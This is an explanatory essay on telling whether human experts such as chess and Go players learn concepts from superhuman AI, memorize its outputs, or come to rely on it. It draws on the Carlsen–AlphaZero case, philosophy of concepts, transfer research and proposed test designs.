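# Telling whether human experts have learned a concept from AI or are imitating its outputs

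## What are the three ways an AI can make an expert better?

In chess, Go, medicine and mathematics, experts work with AI programs that outperform them at some part of the job, and many experts then get better results. They can improve in three ways. *Memorization* means storing the AI's answers to particular cases and reproducing them when those cases recur. *Concept acquisition* means learning a principle that the expert can apply to new cases without the AI. *Learned reliance* means consulting the AI and knowing when to follow it, without being able to produce its answers alone. Each can improve an expert's results by the same amount, so you cannot tell from the results alone which one occurred.

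Magnus Carlsen, then the world chess champion, had a year of this kind in 2019. Late in 2018 he had struggled to keep his title against Fabiano Caruana. In April 2019 he won a tournament in Shamkir, Azerbaijan, by two points, a margin that DW's *Chess* (2019) compared to winning a Champions League final 5–0, and he soon won another tournament in Germany. Between the title match and these wins, DeepMind had published 200 new games by AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, and Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan had published *Game Changer*, a book about how the program plays. In *When Magnus met AlphaZero*, Nielsen (2019), who headed Carlsen's analytical team, quotes him as saying that June that he had become "a very different player in terms of style". Carlsen credited both AlphaZero and the grandmaster Daniil Dubov.

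The Spectator's *Déjà vu* (2019) had already concluded that Carlsen, a quick learner, had absorbed lessons from AlphaZero's games. He may well have, but his run of wins would look much the same if he had memorized some of AlphaZero's opening moves, if the wins had come mostly from Dubov's ideas, or if he was simply enjoying chess again, as DW thought he was.

In a similar case in Go, the European champion Fan Hui lost 5–0 to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in October 2015 and then trained against it. Business Insider's *A Go player increased their global ranking by 300 places* reports that he rose from about 600th in the world to about 300th in three months. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* quotes him telling Wired that the matches made him see the game "completely differently". This remark is more direct evidence of what he learned than his ranking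 is, but a player who has memorized many strong replies might also feel that the game looks different.

### What an engine computes

An *engine* is a program that plays a board game and rates positions and moves. It combines search with evaluation. According to the FAQ for Stockfish, a leading chess engine, the program tries each of its own moves, then each of the opponent's replies, then its own answers to those, and so on, one half-move deeper at a time. It gives the position at the end of each sequence a number, called the evaluation. It then works backwards, assuming that both sides choose the moves that are best for them, and picks the move that leads to the highest number.

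A full search of this kind soon becomes impossible because a chess player usually has 20 to 40 legal moves. Even at millions of positions a second, a program that examined them all could search only about eight to ten half-moves ahead. Stockfish therefore discards most branches early. According to its developers, version 15.1 at depth 50 follows an average of about 1.5 moves at each step. That is roughly 1.5⁵⁰, or 640 million, positions. A full search to the same depth with 30 moves a turn would have to examine 30⁵⁰ positions, a number with 74 digits.

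The evaluation once measured material: +1.0 meant an advantage worth one pawn. Stockfish's makers have since tied it to the chance of winning, so that +1.0 now stands for a 50% chance of a win, and 0.0 for equal chances with a draw almost certain. Those probabilities come from games of Stockfish against itself, and they shift with the opponent and the time allowed. The chess site Lichess uses a different conversion, which a user set beside Stockfish's in the forum question *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?* With *c* as the evaluation in hundredths of a pawn, it runs:

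Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × c)) − 1)

For an advantage of +1.0 (*c* = 100), this gives 59%. On Stockfish's scale, +1.0 means about half wins and half draws, which comes to 75% if a draw counts as half a win. Go engines usually report a *win rate* instead of an advantage in pawns. This is the program's estimate of how often the player to move would win from the current position. Any claim that people's moves have become "better" by some number of points depends on a scale like one of these.

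AlphaZero relies far more on evaluation and far less on search than the version of Stockfish it beat. A neural network, trained only on games the program played against itself, selects which moves to examine. AlphaZero examined about 60 thousand positions a second against Stockfish's 60 million, yet it won 155 games and lost 6 in a match of 1,000 (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018, *AlphaZero*). More search cannot explain that result, but it could explain part of AlphaZero's lead over people, because a human grandmaster considers only hundreds of moves per decision and AlphaZero considers tens of thousands. Newer versions of Stockfish also use a neural network.

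These programs are *superhuman* in the sense that the best human players can no longer compete with them. Go programs reached this level in March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. A year later it beat Ke Jie, who had adopted some of its tactics, according to KQED. In chess the gap is now so wide that Stockfish's makers call it almost impossible to rate their program on the human scale, because some human would first have to score a handful of wins and draws against it.

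An engine outputs a move, a number and a *line* (a particular sequence of moves from a particular position), but gives no reasons for them. Stockfish doesn't even label moves as blunders or brilliancies; websites add those labels. Somebody has to work out any explanation from the moves.

### One position, three routes

A position from one of AlphaZero's games in the Grünfeld Defence shows how the routes differ. In this opening, Black places a bishop on g7, directly in front of the castled king on g8. (Letters name the board's columns and numbers name its rows. The h-column is on White's far right.) In a test game that DeepMind ran for *Game Changer*, AlphaZero played White and pushed its h-pawn three times in a row, to h4, h5 and, on move 19, h6.

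The pawn on h6 attacks Black's bishop. The bishop cannot safely capture the pawn, which a white bishop and a white rook protect, and can only retreat to the corner square, h8. Black's king then cannot move, because Black's own rook, bishop and pawns occupy four of the five squares around it and the white pawn guards the fifth. The queens were already off the board, so White had no quick checkmate in view, but Black stayed cramped and AlphaZero won.

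Suppose three versions of Carlsen have each gone through this game. The first has memorized it. If an opponent repeats the same eighteen moves, he correctly pushes the pawn to h6 at once. If the opponent plays a different eighteenth move, this Carlsen has no memorized reply and must think as he did before he heard of AlphaZero.

The second understands why the move works. A pawn fixed on h6 takes squares from Black's king and shuts in Black's bishop, and because the damage is lasting, White can take time to inflict it, or even give up a pawn for it. He can use the idea in positions that AlphaZero never reached. The real Carlsen played such a game against Shakhriyar Mamedyarov in Stavanger in June 2019. It was another Grünfeld, but the queens were still on the board, White had castled, and Black's queen had gone off to win a pawn. Carlsen advanced his pawn to h6 on moves 13 to 15, and Black's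 bishop went into the corner. Nielsen explains that if Black tries to break free by advancing the pawn in front of the rook, a check along the diagonal to the king is often deadly, and that White can meanwhile prepare a slow advance. He judges Black "strategically" lost despite the extra pawn.

The game, which Mamedyarov drew after 46 moves, is one of the clearest signs of AlphaZero's influence on Carlsen that year, but it is not conclusive. Carlsen may have worked out the whole advance at home and been partly remembering it. Nielsen was also praising his own player, in a magazine whose publisher had brought out *Game Changer*. *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)* (Doknjas, 2022) points out that players had long known the advance, and that neural-network engines differ from older ones in how highly they rate it. If Carlsen did gain a concept here, it was a better sense of when the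 benefits of a familiar plan outweigh its drawbacks.

The third Carlsen has the position on a screen with an engine running. The engine suggests h6. He does not see the point, but he plays it because he knows the engine is rarely wrong in positions like this. He is treating the engine as an *oracle*, a source whose answers he accepts because it is reliable, not because he understands the reasons. This also takes skill. Nielsen gives an example from an earlier Carlsen–Mamedyarov game, where Stockfish first rated the corresponding push by Black as bad and then, after more search, as completely equal. An experienced user knows to wait before trusting the first evaluation. Without the engine, though, this Carlsen is no stronger than he was, and because tournament rules ban engines during play, what he has learned can help him only in preparation.

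*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways an engine may be ahead of people: greater computing power, new ways of reasoning with familiar knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. If an expert learns a concept from the engine and can use it unaided, that is evidence that the engine's advantage is more than speed. Memorizing or trusting the engine's answers doesn't provide this evidence, because those answers would help the expert just as much if the engine only calculated faster.

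### Real experts mix the routes

Real players are a mix of these three. Top grandmasters prepare their openings with engines, and they come to the board with memorized lines, some understanding of the ideas behind them, and a good deal of trust in evaluations they never checked. In the third game of the world championship match in Geneva in November 2026, the champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, played his opening moves almost instantly while his challenger, Javokhir Sindarov, used up his time. The Pioneer's *Gukesh out-prepares Sindarov as third game ends in draw* (2026) reports that Sindarov thought that until move 15 his opponent "knew everything". Gukesh thanked the team that had prepared the line and added that he "knew some of the plans in this structure", which is knowledge he could still use after the line ended. Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026)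 describes preparation as memorizing the moves in a player's file and understanding why they are supposed to be good.

Sometimes a single game shows where a player stops relying on memory and starts relying on understanding. Later in 2019 Carlsen played Maxim Matlakov on the Isle of Man and aimed for a sharp pawn sacrifice that AlphaZero had played against Stockfish. On move 13 Matlakov put his queen on a different square from the one that would have led back into AlphaZero's game. Carlsen continued in the same style, giving up material for lasting pressure, but on move 21 he made a mistake that Nielsen calls "the right plan, but the wrong execution". A player reciting a memorized line does not usually make that kind of mistake. Carlsen won in 80 moves, partly through memory and partly through his grasp of the plan.

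So when an expert improves, the useful question is normally how much each route contributed. Suppose a player used to find the best move in 60 of 100 test positions and now finds it in 75. Twelve of the extra fifteen might be positions the player had studied with the engine and three might be new, or the other way round. The total gain is the same in both cases, but a player who improved mostly on new positions has learned something quite different from one who improved mostly on studied positions.

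### Why so much of the evidence comes from board games

Researchers who want to estimate those shares have mostly turned to chess and Go, partly because the quality of play can be measured. Players have Elo ratings, which predict the score between any two opponents, and an engine can grade every move. Schut and colleagues add that people have built up chess knowledge over a very long time, so what humans already knew is fairly well defined, and that new ideas are easier to test in chess than at the frontier of science or medicine.

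The records are also nearly complete. Scientific American describes a study in which Minkyu Shin of City University of Hong Kong and his colleagues took 5.8 million moves from professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021. They used the engine KataGo to compare the win rate after each human move with the win rate after the AI's choice, simulating 10,000 continuations for every decision.

The break between the periods before and after AI is also clearer in Go than in chess. Go players had no superhuman opponent before 2016 and could study AI moves in detail from 2017. The quality of their decisions had been roughly flat for 66 years and began to rise at that point. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning champion, in 1997, and grandmasters had worked with strong engines for years before AlphaZero's first games appeared in December 2017.

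Grading by engine makes the routes harder to tell apart. A move gets a good mark when the engine rates it close to its own choice, so players can raise their marks either by memorizing the engine's moves or by understanding them. Shin's group therefore had to test whether memorization explained the rise they found.

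## What is it to have a concept rather than a stored answer?

A player who finds the engine's move in an unfamiliar position has done more than repeat a memorized answer, but whether they have learned a concept depends on what having a concept means. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, call concepts the building blocks of thoughts, but philosophers disagree about what kind of thing they are. Some hold that a concept is a representation in the mind. Others hold that it is an ability, so that having the concept of a trapped piece means being able to pick out trapped pieces and draw the right conclusions about them. The ability view is more useful here because we can test a grandmaster's abilities without having to inspect their mental representations, which nobody can do.

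### Concepts as abilities

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a condition on this ability, which he called the *Generality Constraint*. Anyone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *b* is F, for any other thing *b* they can think about, and that *a* is G, for any other property G they grasp. A player who can think "this bishop is shut in" must also be able to think that a rook is shut in, and that the bishop is undefended. A player who has stored only "in this position, push the pawn to h6" has no separate idea of being shut in to apply to another piece.

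Philosophers dispute how far the ability has to reach. *The generality of particular thought* objects to two arguments for Evans's strong version and defends a weaker one. A weaker requirement seems more realistic for experts, since a chess idea that works only for bishops may still be a concept. The constraint also concerns only which thoughts a person can have, so a player could satisfy it and still be wrong about every rook on the board.

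For the philosopher Alison Hills, understanding does involve getting things right. People who understand why something is so can follow an explanation of it, give one in their own words, and draw the right conclusion in a similar but different case. She argues that testimony can pass on knowledge without this understanding. Suppose a trainer tells a student that the pawn push to h6 is strong because it takes a square from Black's king. The trainer is reliable, so the student now knows that the move is good and why. Then the trainer moves Black's rook away from f8 and asks whether the push is still as strong. The change matters a good deal because the king can now escape to f8, but the student may have no idea how to answer. Hills concludes that understanding must be more than knowledge, since someone can have the knowledge without these abilities.

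Philosophers who treat understanding as a kind of knowledge reply that the student knows too little. If the trainer had explained how the pawn and Black's own pieces together leave the king without a move, the student could have answered the question about the rook. On this view, testimony can pass on understanding if there is enough of it. Hills can answer that the student still has to draw the conclusion herself, however many facts she is told. The dispute is hard to settle, but both sides expect someone who understands the move to cope with the changed position. Both would also expect an engine's bare recommendation to convey little understanding, because it lacks even the trainer's one-sentence reason.

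### Seeing the principle, and noticing that it applies

Psychologists have tested something close to this ability in physics. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 textbook problems on cards to eight advanced doctoral students (the experts) and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. They asked everyone to sort the problems, without pencil and paper, by how they would solve them. Both sets of students made about the same number of groups (8.4 and 8.6 on average) but used different criteria. All eight undergraduates put together two problems about rotating disks, and seven put together two about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the eight doctoral students put together two problems that looked quite different but can both be solved using conservation of energy, and six put together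 two that call for Newton's second law.

Chi and her colleagues then wrote 20 new problems in which the same objects appeared under different laws. Two of the problems were identical except for the question at the end. A student who had taken one mechanics course sorted the problems only by surface features. He labeled two of them "conservation of energy" because they mentioned energy, although the solution depends on momentum. A physics professor's sorting differed from the researchers' on only one problem. A fourth-year undergraduate fell in between, noticing the underlying laws but splitting the force problems by the objects in them. Each of these results comes from one person, so they illustrate the difference but don't measure its size.

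In another part of the study, people had three minutes to say everything they could about problems of a given type. On inclined planes, one novice talked about the angle, the block's mass and friction, and mentioned the conservation of energy only at the end. One expert began with Newton's laws and the conservation of energy, and said under what conditions each can be used.

Later work suggests that the contrast between experts and novices is less sharp. *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures* (Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer) reports that the sorting result often fails to replicate, because it depends heavily on which problems the researchers choose. *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices* (Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre) found that experts relied mostly on the underlying principle, but that surface resemblances still made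 their judgments worse.

People in the sorting task were told to look for similarities in the solutions. *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) tested whether people notice such a similarity without being told to look. In the test problem, a doctor must destroy a stomach tumor with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumor would also kill the healthy tissue in front of it, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumor. Only 8% of 50 students found it without help.

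Other students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads are mined so that only small groups can pass, so he splits his army into groups and sends them down different roads to arrive together. In one experiment, students memorized this story and two irrelevant ones for what they thought was a study of recall, then tried the tumor problem. Of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might help, 11 found the solution. Of the 15 who got no hint, three did, but two of those three gave incomplete answers and said they had not considered using the stories. Both groups remembered the story about equally well, recalling on average 32 and 34 of its 43 parts.

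When Gick and Holyoak dropped the two irrelevant stories, 43% of the students found the solution before any hint and 76% had found it by the end. Many of the students who had not found it before the hint had therefore stored the answer and could adapt it to a very different problem, but had not noticed that it applied. Someone who has a concept in the full sense can both notice when it is relevant and apply it. A test that tells experts that a learned idea is relevant therefore measures only whether they can apply it.

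A second example helps people notice when an idea applies. In *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (1983), the same researchers gave some people two stories with the same solution. When describing what the stories had in common, people often worked out the general idea, and the better their version of it, the better they did on the new problem. A written statement of the principle helped people who had read two stories but not those who had read one. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that two examples worked better than one, both before and after a hint. These were all short experiments, mostly with students who had no stake in the subject, and a grandmaster who studies an engine's games for months has many more chances to compare examples. Still, the results suggest that someone who has studied a single AlphaZero game may remember all of it and not recognize the idea when it comes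 up elsewhere.

### The objection from chunking

Chess skill may itself consist largely of stored patterns, which is a serious objection to drawing a sharp line between concepts and stored answers. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a master, a good club player and a beginner chess positions for five seconds each and asked them to rebuild each position from memory. With middle-game positions of about 25 pieces, the master placed around 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master lost his advantage, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

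The master evidently did not have a better memory for everything. Chase and Simon proposed that he saw the board as a handful of *chunks*, familiar groups of perhaps four or five pieces, and could remember each group as a single item. They thought good moves come from the same quick recognition. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found that masters examine better moves than weaker players, but not more of them. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* explains that later studies found experts still have a small advantage on random boards. This fits the theory quite well, since a few familiar groups will turn up on a random board by chance.

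Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, support the usual estimate that a master knows about 50,000 chunks. A player who knows that many could find good moves in a position nobody had reached before, because most new positions contain many familiar patterns. Success in new cases, which Hills treats as a sign of understanding, might then come from remembering patterns smaller than a whole position.

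Memory for whole positions does not explain the master's performance. In a test with nine positions from a book of chess puzzles, he recognized four within a second, but he rebuilt those only slightly more accurately than the others (83% of the pieces compared with 79%). The evidence is limited to one player and nine positions, but it counts against the simplest kind of memorization.

It is less clear how abstract the chunks are. The psychologist Dennis Holding suggested that one chunk could represent the same pattern in different parts of the board. Gobet and Simon took this to mean that a chunk would store a relation, such as a bishop attacking a knight that a pawn protects, without storing the squares. They tested an extreme version of the idea with mirror images. Flipping a position from left to right preserves every attack and defense and, apart from rare cases involving castling, the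 position's value. Someone who stored only relations should therefore remember the flipped position as well as the original.

In a computer model whose chunks did include the squares, recall of normal positions averaged 65%, and flipping them lowered it to 53%. Recall of random positions never rose above about 23%. Gobet and Simon then tested 25 human players and found that mirror-image changes impaired their recall too. They concluded that each chunk is a specific pattern in a specific place, although they allow that players may store more abstract patterns as well. Chess players have a good reason to remember the place. A white bishop on e3 with a pawn behind it on d2 controls nine squares of an otherwise empty board, but it controls only one if the bishop is on h7 and the pawn is on g6.

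These experiments tested players' memory of positions after a few seconds, not their choice of moves. A master might rebuild a flipped position less accurately and still know what to play in it. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that an expert either has a concept or has only memorized something.

### A scale from positions to relations

It makes more sense to ask how general the expert's knowledge is. Knowledge of whole positions is the most specific kind, and it is all Carlsen would have if he had only memorized AlphaZero's Grünfeld game.

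A player who has stored a local pattern can find good moves in new positions, even if he doesn't know why they work. Whenever he sees Black's king on g8 behind its usual pawns, with the bishop on g7, he considers advancing the h-pawn. The rest of the board can look quite different, and the opening need not be a Grünfeld.

The relation between the pieces, in this case a fixed pawn that cramps a king and its defender, is at the general end of the scale. A player who grasps this relation can use it when Black has castled on the other side, with the king on b8 and White's pawn heading for a6, or when playing Black against a king on g1. The physicists who grouped problems by conservation laws were near this end, and the fourth-year student who separated force problems by their objects was somewhere in the middle.

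The difference between learning a concept and memorizing local patterns is a matter of degree. The evidence that a player has learned the concept is stronger when the new positions they solve share fewer pieces and squares with the ones they studied. The same player can have a general grasp of one AlphaZero plan but only a few memorized moves for another.

### The AlphaZero study's "unit of knowledge"

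Schut and colleagues, who tried to teach AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters, needed a definition they could apply to a computer program. They define a concept as a "unit of knowledge". It is knowledge because it helps with some task, and a unit because it contains nothing irrelevant. In their example, a person who has grasped the concept of a beak can use it to identify beaks on birds. In practice, they count something as a concept if one agent can pass it to another and the second then does better at a task.

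Inside AlphaZero, they represent a concept as a vector *v*, a list of numbers that marks a direction in the activity of the program's neural network. They compare a line that AlphaZero prefers with an inferior one. Let z⁺ₜ stand for the network's activity at step *t* of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ for its activity at the same step of the inferior line. They then look for

the *v* with the smallest ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · z⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · z⁻ₜ at every step *t*.

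The inequality requires that the better line score at least as high on the concept throughout. For concepts that a good plan avoids, such as losing a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality. The quantity ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in *v*. Keeping it small tends to make most of those numbers zero, which is how the researchers isolate a "unit" of "knowledge".

To check that a concept can be taught, researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of the relevant positions. They trained it on some of the concept's *prototypes*, positions in which that concept drives AlphaZero's plan, and tested it on other prototypes. After training, it agreed with the finished program more often, and it improved more than it did when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Memorizing whole positions cannot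 explain this improvement, because the test positions were new.

However, the test does not show how far along the scale the student network got. The researchers randomly split the prototypes into training and test positions, so the two sets may have shared local patterns. The network trained on a concept also improved on random positions, which suggests that it had learned something broader than the one unit.

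The definition does not require a player to put the concept into words. The method produces no written description, and the grandmasters saw no labels. Schut and colleagues argue that any description would make a new concept sound like old ones, since the words already have meanings, and that a new concept might need a new word. Chase and Simon's work gives this some support: if masters recognize patterns too fast to observe themselves doing it, a player could have a concept and be unable to describe it. On Hills's account, such a player would not fully understand why the moves work. Without a description, it is also hard to tell whether two players have learned the same thing.

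The definition also says nothing about knowing a concept's limits, and this seems to me the more serious gap.

Every prototype is a position in which the concept works, so a student who applied the concept everywhere could still score well on the prototypes. Testing the network on random positions would expose gross overuse, but not mistakes in positions that closely resemble the prototypes. The physics expert who discussed inclined planes could say when each law applies, and a chess player likewise needs to know when to push the h-pawn. The push achieves less if Black's king can escape through f8, and it may waste time if Black can open the center first.

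## Which behaviour would show that a concept has transferred?

*Transfer* means using in one setting something learned in another. Several kinds of behaviour suggest that a concept has transferred, but each could instead result from memorization or learned reliance. The player may also have known the idea already, or may have become better at chess in general. Or the training may have caused *priming*, in which recent examples change what a person looks for without teaching them anything new about the idea.

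### New cases, and opponents who leave the line

The most basic sign is that people succeed on new cases in an *unaided test*, which they take without access to the AI. Neither learned reliance nor memory of whole cases can produce this result.

The cases have to be new because practice can greatly improve people's performance through memory alone, even when they know a rule that covers every case. In an experiment by Logan and Klapp, cited in a National Academies volume, people practised alphabet arithmetic, with sums such as A + 2 = C. Anyone can solve these by counting along the alphabet. With practice, people began to remember the answers instead, which helped them very little with sums they had not practised.

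Experts can still succeed on new cases by relying on local patterns, so researchers have to decide how different a test case must be from the training cases. For written claims, Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes checking both wording and meaning to keep paraphrases of practised claims out of the test. A chess researcher could count how many pieces stand on the same squares as in training, and could include positions where the pattern appears on the other side of the board. The players also need a test on comparable positions before training, since some may already be able to find the moves.

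In a real game, the opponent sometimes creates the new case by playing an unexpected move. When Matlakov put his queen on an unexpected square, Carlsen could no longer follow AlphaZero's game from memory. Good play after such a deviation shows that the player has more than a single memorized line. But professionals prepare many branches, and a spectator cannot tell which replies they prepared for. Shin's group had a similar problem with professional Go games. A strong player may also find a good continuation through ordinary skill. To account for this, researchers would need to compare equally strong players who have not studied the AI's games and who face the same deviation. The most useful deviations change the right move, as moving Black's rook off f8 might do just before White's push to h6.

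### Foils and wrong advice

A *foil* is a test case where the learned idea seems to apply but doesn't. For the h-pawn plan, a foil could have the usual castled king and bishop on g7, but Black would be ready to open the center before the pawn arrives.

Suppose that before training a player pushes the pawn in 50% of the positions where the push is right and in 30% of the foils. After training, the player pushes in 70% of the positions where it is right. If the player now also pushes in 50% of the foils, the gap is still 20 points, and the player has only become more inclined to push. If the figure for foils falls to 25%, the gap has grown to 45 points, and the player has learned something about when the push works. Priming or applying a local pattern too widely would raise both figures. A lower figure for foils could also come from calculation, though, because a strong player with enough time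 can work out that the push fails in a given position without any general idea of why it works in others.

People do overextend what they learn from an AI. In *Transferable XAI* (2026), 16 university students received explanations of an AI's predictions in one domain and then worked with its predictions in another. With no explanation for the second domain, the students applied what they had learned in the first and struggled to understand the new predictions. One did mental arithmetic with the first system's factors.

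Foils also work outside games. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) describes how people might learn to judge health claims with an AI's help. One rule they would learn is that a finding may not hold for people unlike those studied. For instance, a finding that a certain sports drink improved trained athletes' performance doesn't show that the drink helps adults who rarely exercise. A trial in office workers who rarely exercise is a foil for this rule, because its participants match the claim closely enough, though not perfectly, for the evidence to count. Someone who has learned only a general distrust of trials will wrongly dismiss the trial.

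Rejecting wrong advice is a similar sign. A researcher can alter the engine's display to recommend a bad move and see whether the player refuses it. A player who always defers to the engine will fail, but one who refuses may have learned the concept or may just have become more suspicious of engines in general. The test therefore also needs right advice, including some that looks odd, with right and wrong advice scored separately. Trattner simulated people who became more cautious without learning any rule. Their accuracy rose by 4.3 percentage points on claims they should have rejected, which would have looked like learning on a test with only bad claims. It rose by the same amount on claims where the evidence called for no verdict, but fell by 9.8 points on claims they should have accepted.

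People who have learned to rely on an engine can also reject some of its mistakes, because they know where it tends to go wrong. For example, an experienced user waits when Stockfish's evaluation is still changing sharply. To rule out this explanation, researchers have to plant an error where the engine is normally reliable and there is no visible sign of a mistake. This is safe in a training exercise but not when treating patients.

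### What each route predicts

The table gives invented percentages of correct answers for the same expert, before any training and after improving by only one route. An answer counts as correct if it meets a standard independent of the AI.

| Test cases (all figures invented) | Before training | Memorization | Concept acquisition | Learned reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen cases, unaided | 50 | 90 | 75 | 50 |
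| New cases, unaided | 50 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Foils, unaided | 70 | 70 | 75 | 70 |
| New cases with right advice from the AI | 80 | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| New cases with planted wrong advice | 35 | 35 | 60 | 20 |

An expert who has learned the concept does nearly as well on new cases as on seen ones, while one who has memorized answers does much worse on new cases, by 40 points in this example. An expert who relies on the AI shows no improvement when working without it, and does worse than before when its advice is wrong, because deferring to it has become a habit.

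These last two experts would score almost the same in ordinary use of the AI. If the AI is right in nine cases out of ten, the expert who has the concept scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87%, and the expert who relies on the AI scores 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%.

A player who has learned only the local pattern might score 70% on new cases, the same as the player who has learned the concept, but only 50% on foils. Memorization can also lower the score on foils if the player mistakes a foil for a very similar position they memorized.

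### Predicting the AI

An expert who understands the AI's idea should often be able to predict what the AI will do in a new position, and explain why, before seeing its answer. The prediction must come first because almost any strong chess player can find a reason for a move such as h6 once an engine has shown it.

However, people can learn an AI's habits without understanding them. A player who has noticed that AlphaZero often advances the pawns at the edge of the board will predict h6 fairly often, but may not know what the move achieves. This knowledge is more about AlphaZero than about chess, and is just as consistent with learned reliance. A wrong prediction is also hard to interpret, since the player may understand the plan but miss a tactic that the engine found many moves ahead.

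Questions about changes to the case are more revealing. Trattner proposes a *flip question*. Given the AI's correct verdict that the evidence about the sports drink is insufficient, people choose which change to the trial would alter that verdict. The right answer is to replace the athletes with adults who do not exercise regularly. The wrong answers are to use younger athletes, extend the trial from eight weeks to ten, or measure performance by cycling instead of running. Repeating the AI's verdict does not help, because it does not contain the answer.

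Trattner calls a task *copyable* if people can get it right by repeating a correct verdict, and *check-requiring* if they cannot. For anyone with an engine, "What should White play?" is copyable, but "Which change would make h6 less effective?" is check-requiring as long as the engine cannot analyse each version. The right answer might be to move Black's rook off f8, and a wrong one to move White's a-pawn one square. But the second question reveals that the idea is relevant, as the hint did in Gick and Holyoak's experiments.

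### Delay and distance

Priming fades, so success after a delay is evidence against priming. Trattner suggests testing people 7 to 14 days after practice, but warns that even this provides little evidence about effects over months. Success after a delay is much weaker evidence against memorization, since professionals can remember opening lines for years. Experts also keep studying during the delay, often with the same engines, so a comparison group has to be tested after the same delay. A poor result may only mean that the person has forgotten something they once understood.

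Far transfer, the use of an idea in a setting unlike the one where the person learned it, seems a more demanding test. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) argue that a century of research made little progress on whether far transfer occurs, because researchers did not specify how the settings differed. They therefore think it is misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer, and propose nine dimensions for classifying transfer.

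Three of these concern what the person learned and what the new task demands:

- the learned skill, which may be a specific procedure or a general principle
- the change in performance, such as greater speed, greater accuracy or a different approach
- the memory demands, which are higher if the person has to recall the idea and recognize that it applies than if someone tells them to use it

The other six concern the setting: the knowledge domain, the physical place, the time elapsed, the purpose (such as study or competition), the social situation and the modality (such as reading, speaking or writing). The biology-teaching review *Transfer* illustrates them with a student who learns some genetics in class and later discusses with a relative whether a baby will have brown eyes. The knowledge domain is almost the same and little time has passed, but the place, purpose and modality have changed.

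Carlsen's game against Mamedyarov in Stavanger has a similar profile. He was playing alone against the clock, a very different setting from studying with his team, but the opening was another Grünfeld. *A Special Issue Introduction*, an overview of cognitive psychology in education, describes near transfer as evidence of retention and far transfer as evidence of conceptual understanding. This holds only if "far" refers to the knowledge domain, where local patterns no longer fit, because a player who repeats a memorized line a year later in another country has shown only a good memory. For the h-pawn plan, far transfer could mean a position in which a different piece does the restricting.

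How far apart two tasks are for a learner is not always obvious to an observer. *Transfer* describes an experiment in which practice at recalling facts about bat wings helped students with a question about airplane wings. In another experiment, practice with one idea from a textbook chapter on evolution did not help with another idea from the same section. A memory experiment in the National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) shows that even a large gain can be narrow. A college student practised for more than a year and raised the number of digits he could remember from about seven to over 70, partly by treating groups of digits as times in races, but the gain was specific to digits.

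Successful far transfer is strong evidence that an expert is not relying on memorization or local patterns, but weaker evidence that the expert learned the concept from the AI. The expert may well have already known a principle general enough to work in distant cases, and only a comparison group can show whether the AI's examples made the difference. Failure to transfer is even weaker evidence that the expert did not learn the concept, because people often have an idea and do not notice that it applies.

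### Teaching the idea, and explaining it

If an expert can teach the idea to someone who has never seen the AI, and the pupil then succeeds on new cases, the pupil cannot be relying on the AI or remembering its answers. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people passed a strategy down a chain of learners. Players collected points by moving through networks, and nobody saw the same network twice. A program had found that accepting losses early led to much larger gains later. The first learners could watch the program's moves, while later ones could watch only people from the generation before them. The last generation still outscored players in chains that had never included a machine.

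The demonstrators had solved new networks themselves, so they were not passing on stored answers. But the learners watched moves without explanations, and an observant pupil can work out a principle from good moves whether or not the teacher understands it. Spoken teaching has the opposite problem, because a teacher can repeat a sentence from a book ("a pawn on h6 takes squares from the king") without being able to use it, and a talented pupil may work out how to apply it.

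Researchers can find out how much the teaching contributes by varying it. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), inexperienced tutors randomly received different written versions of what expert tutors know, then each replied to five conversations that ended in a student's mistake. In chess, some pupils could learn from a player who had studied the AI's concept and others from an equally strong player who had studied something else.

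Whether experts can explain the idea is weak evidence of whether they have learned it. People can rationalize a move they copied. The terms used in chess commentary, such as space, pressure and weak squares, fit so many moves that a grandmaster can fluently explain one he would never have considered. One way to measure this would be to tell some players that the engine recommends a move it actually rates as poor. If their explanations sound as convincing as explanations of good moves, then fluency is little evidence of understanding.

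People can also use ideas they cannot state. In Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment, all participants wrote down how they approached the task, and three people independently judged whether each description mentioned the strategy of accepting losses on purpose. In the groups whose first generation included machines, about 30% to 50% of each generation mentioned it. Some of the others had presumably not learned the strategy, but some may have used it without describing it. Almost nobody in the all-human groups mentioned it, so comparing the groups is more informative than any single description.

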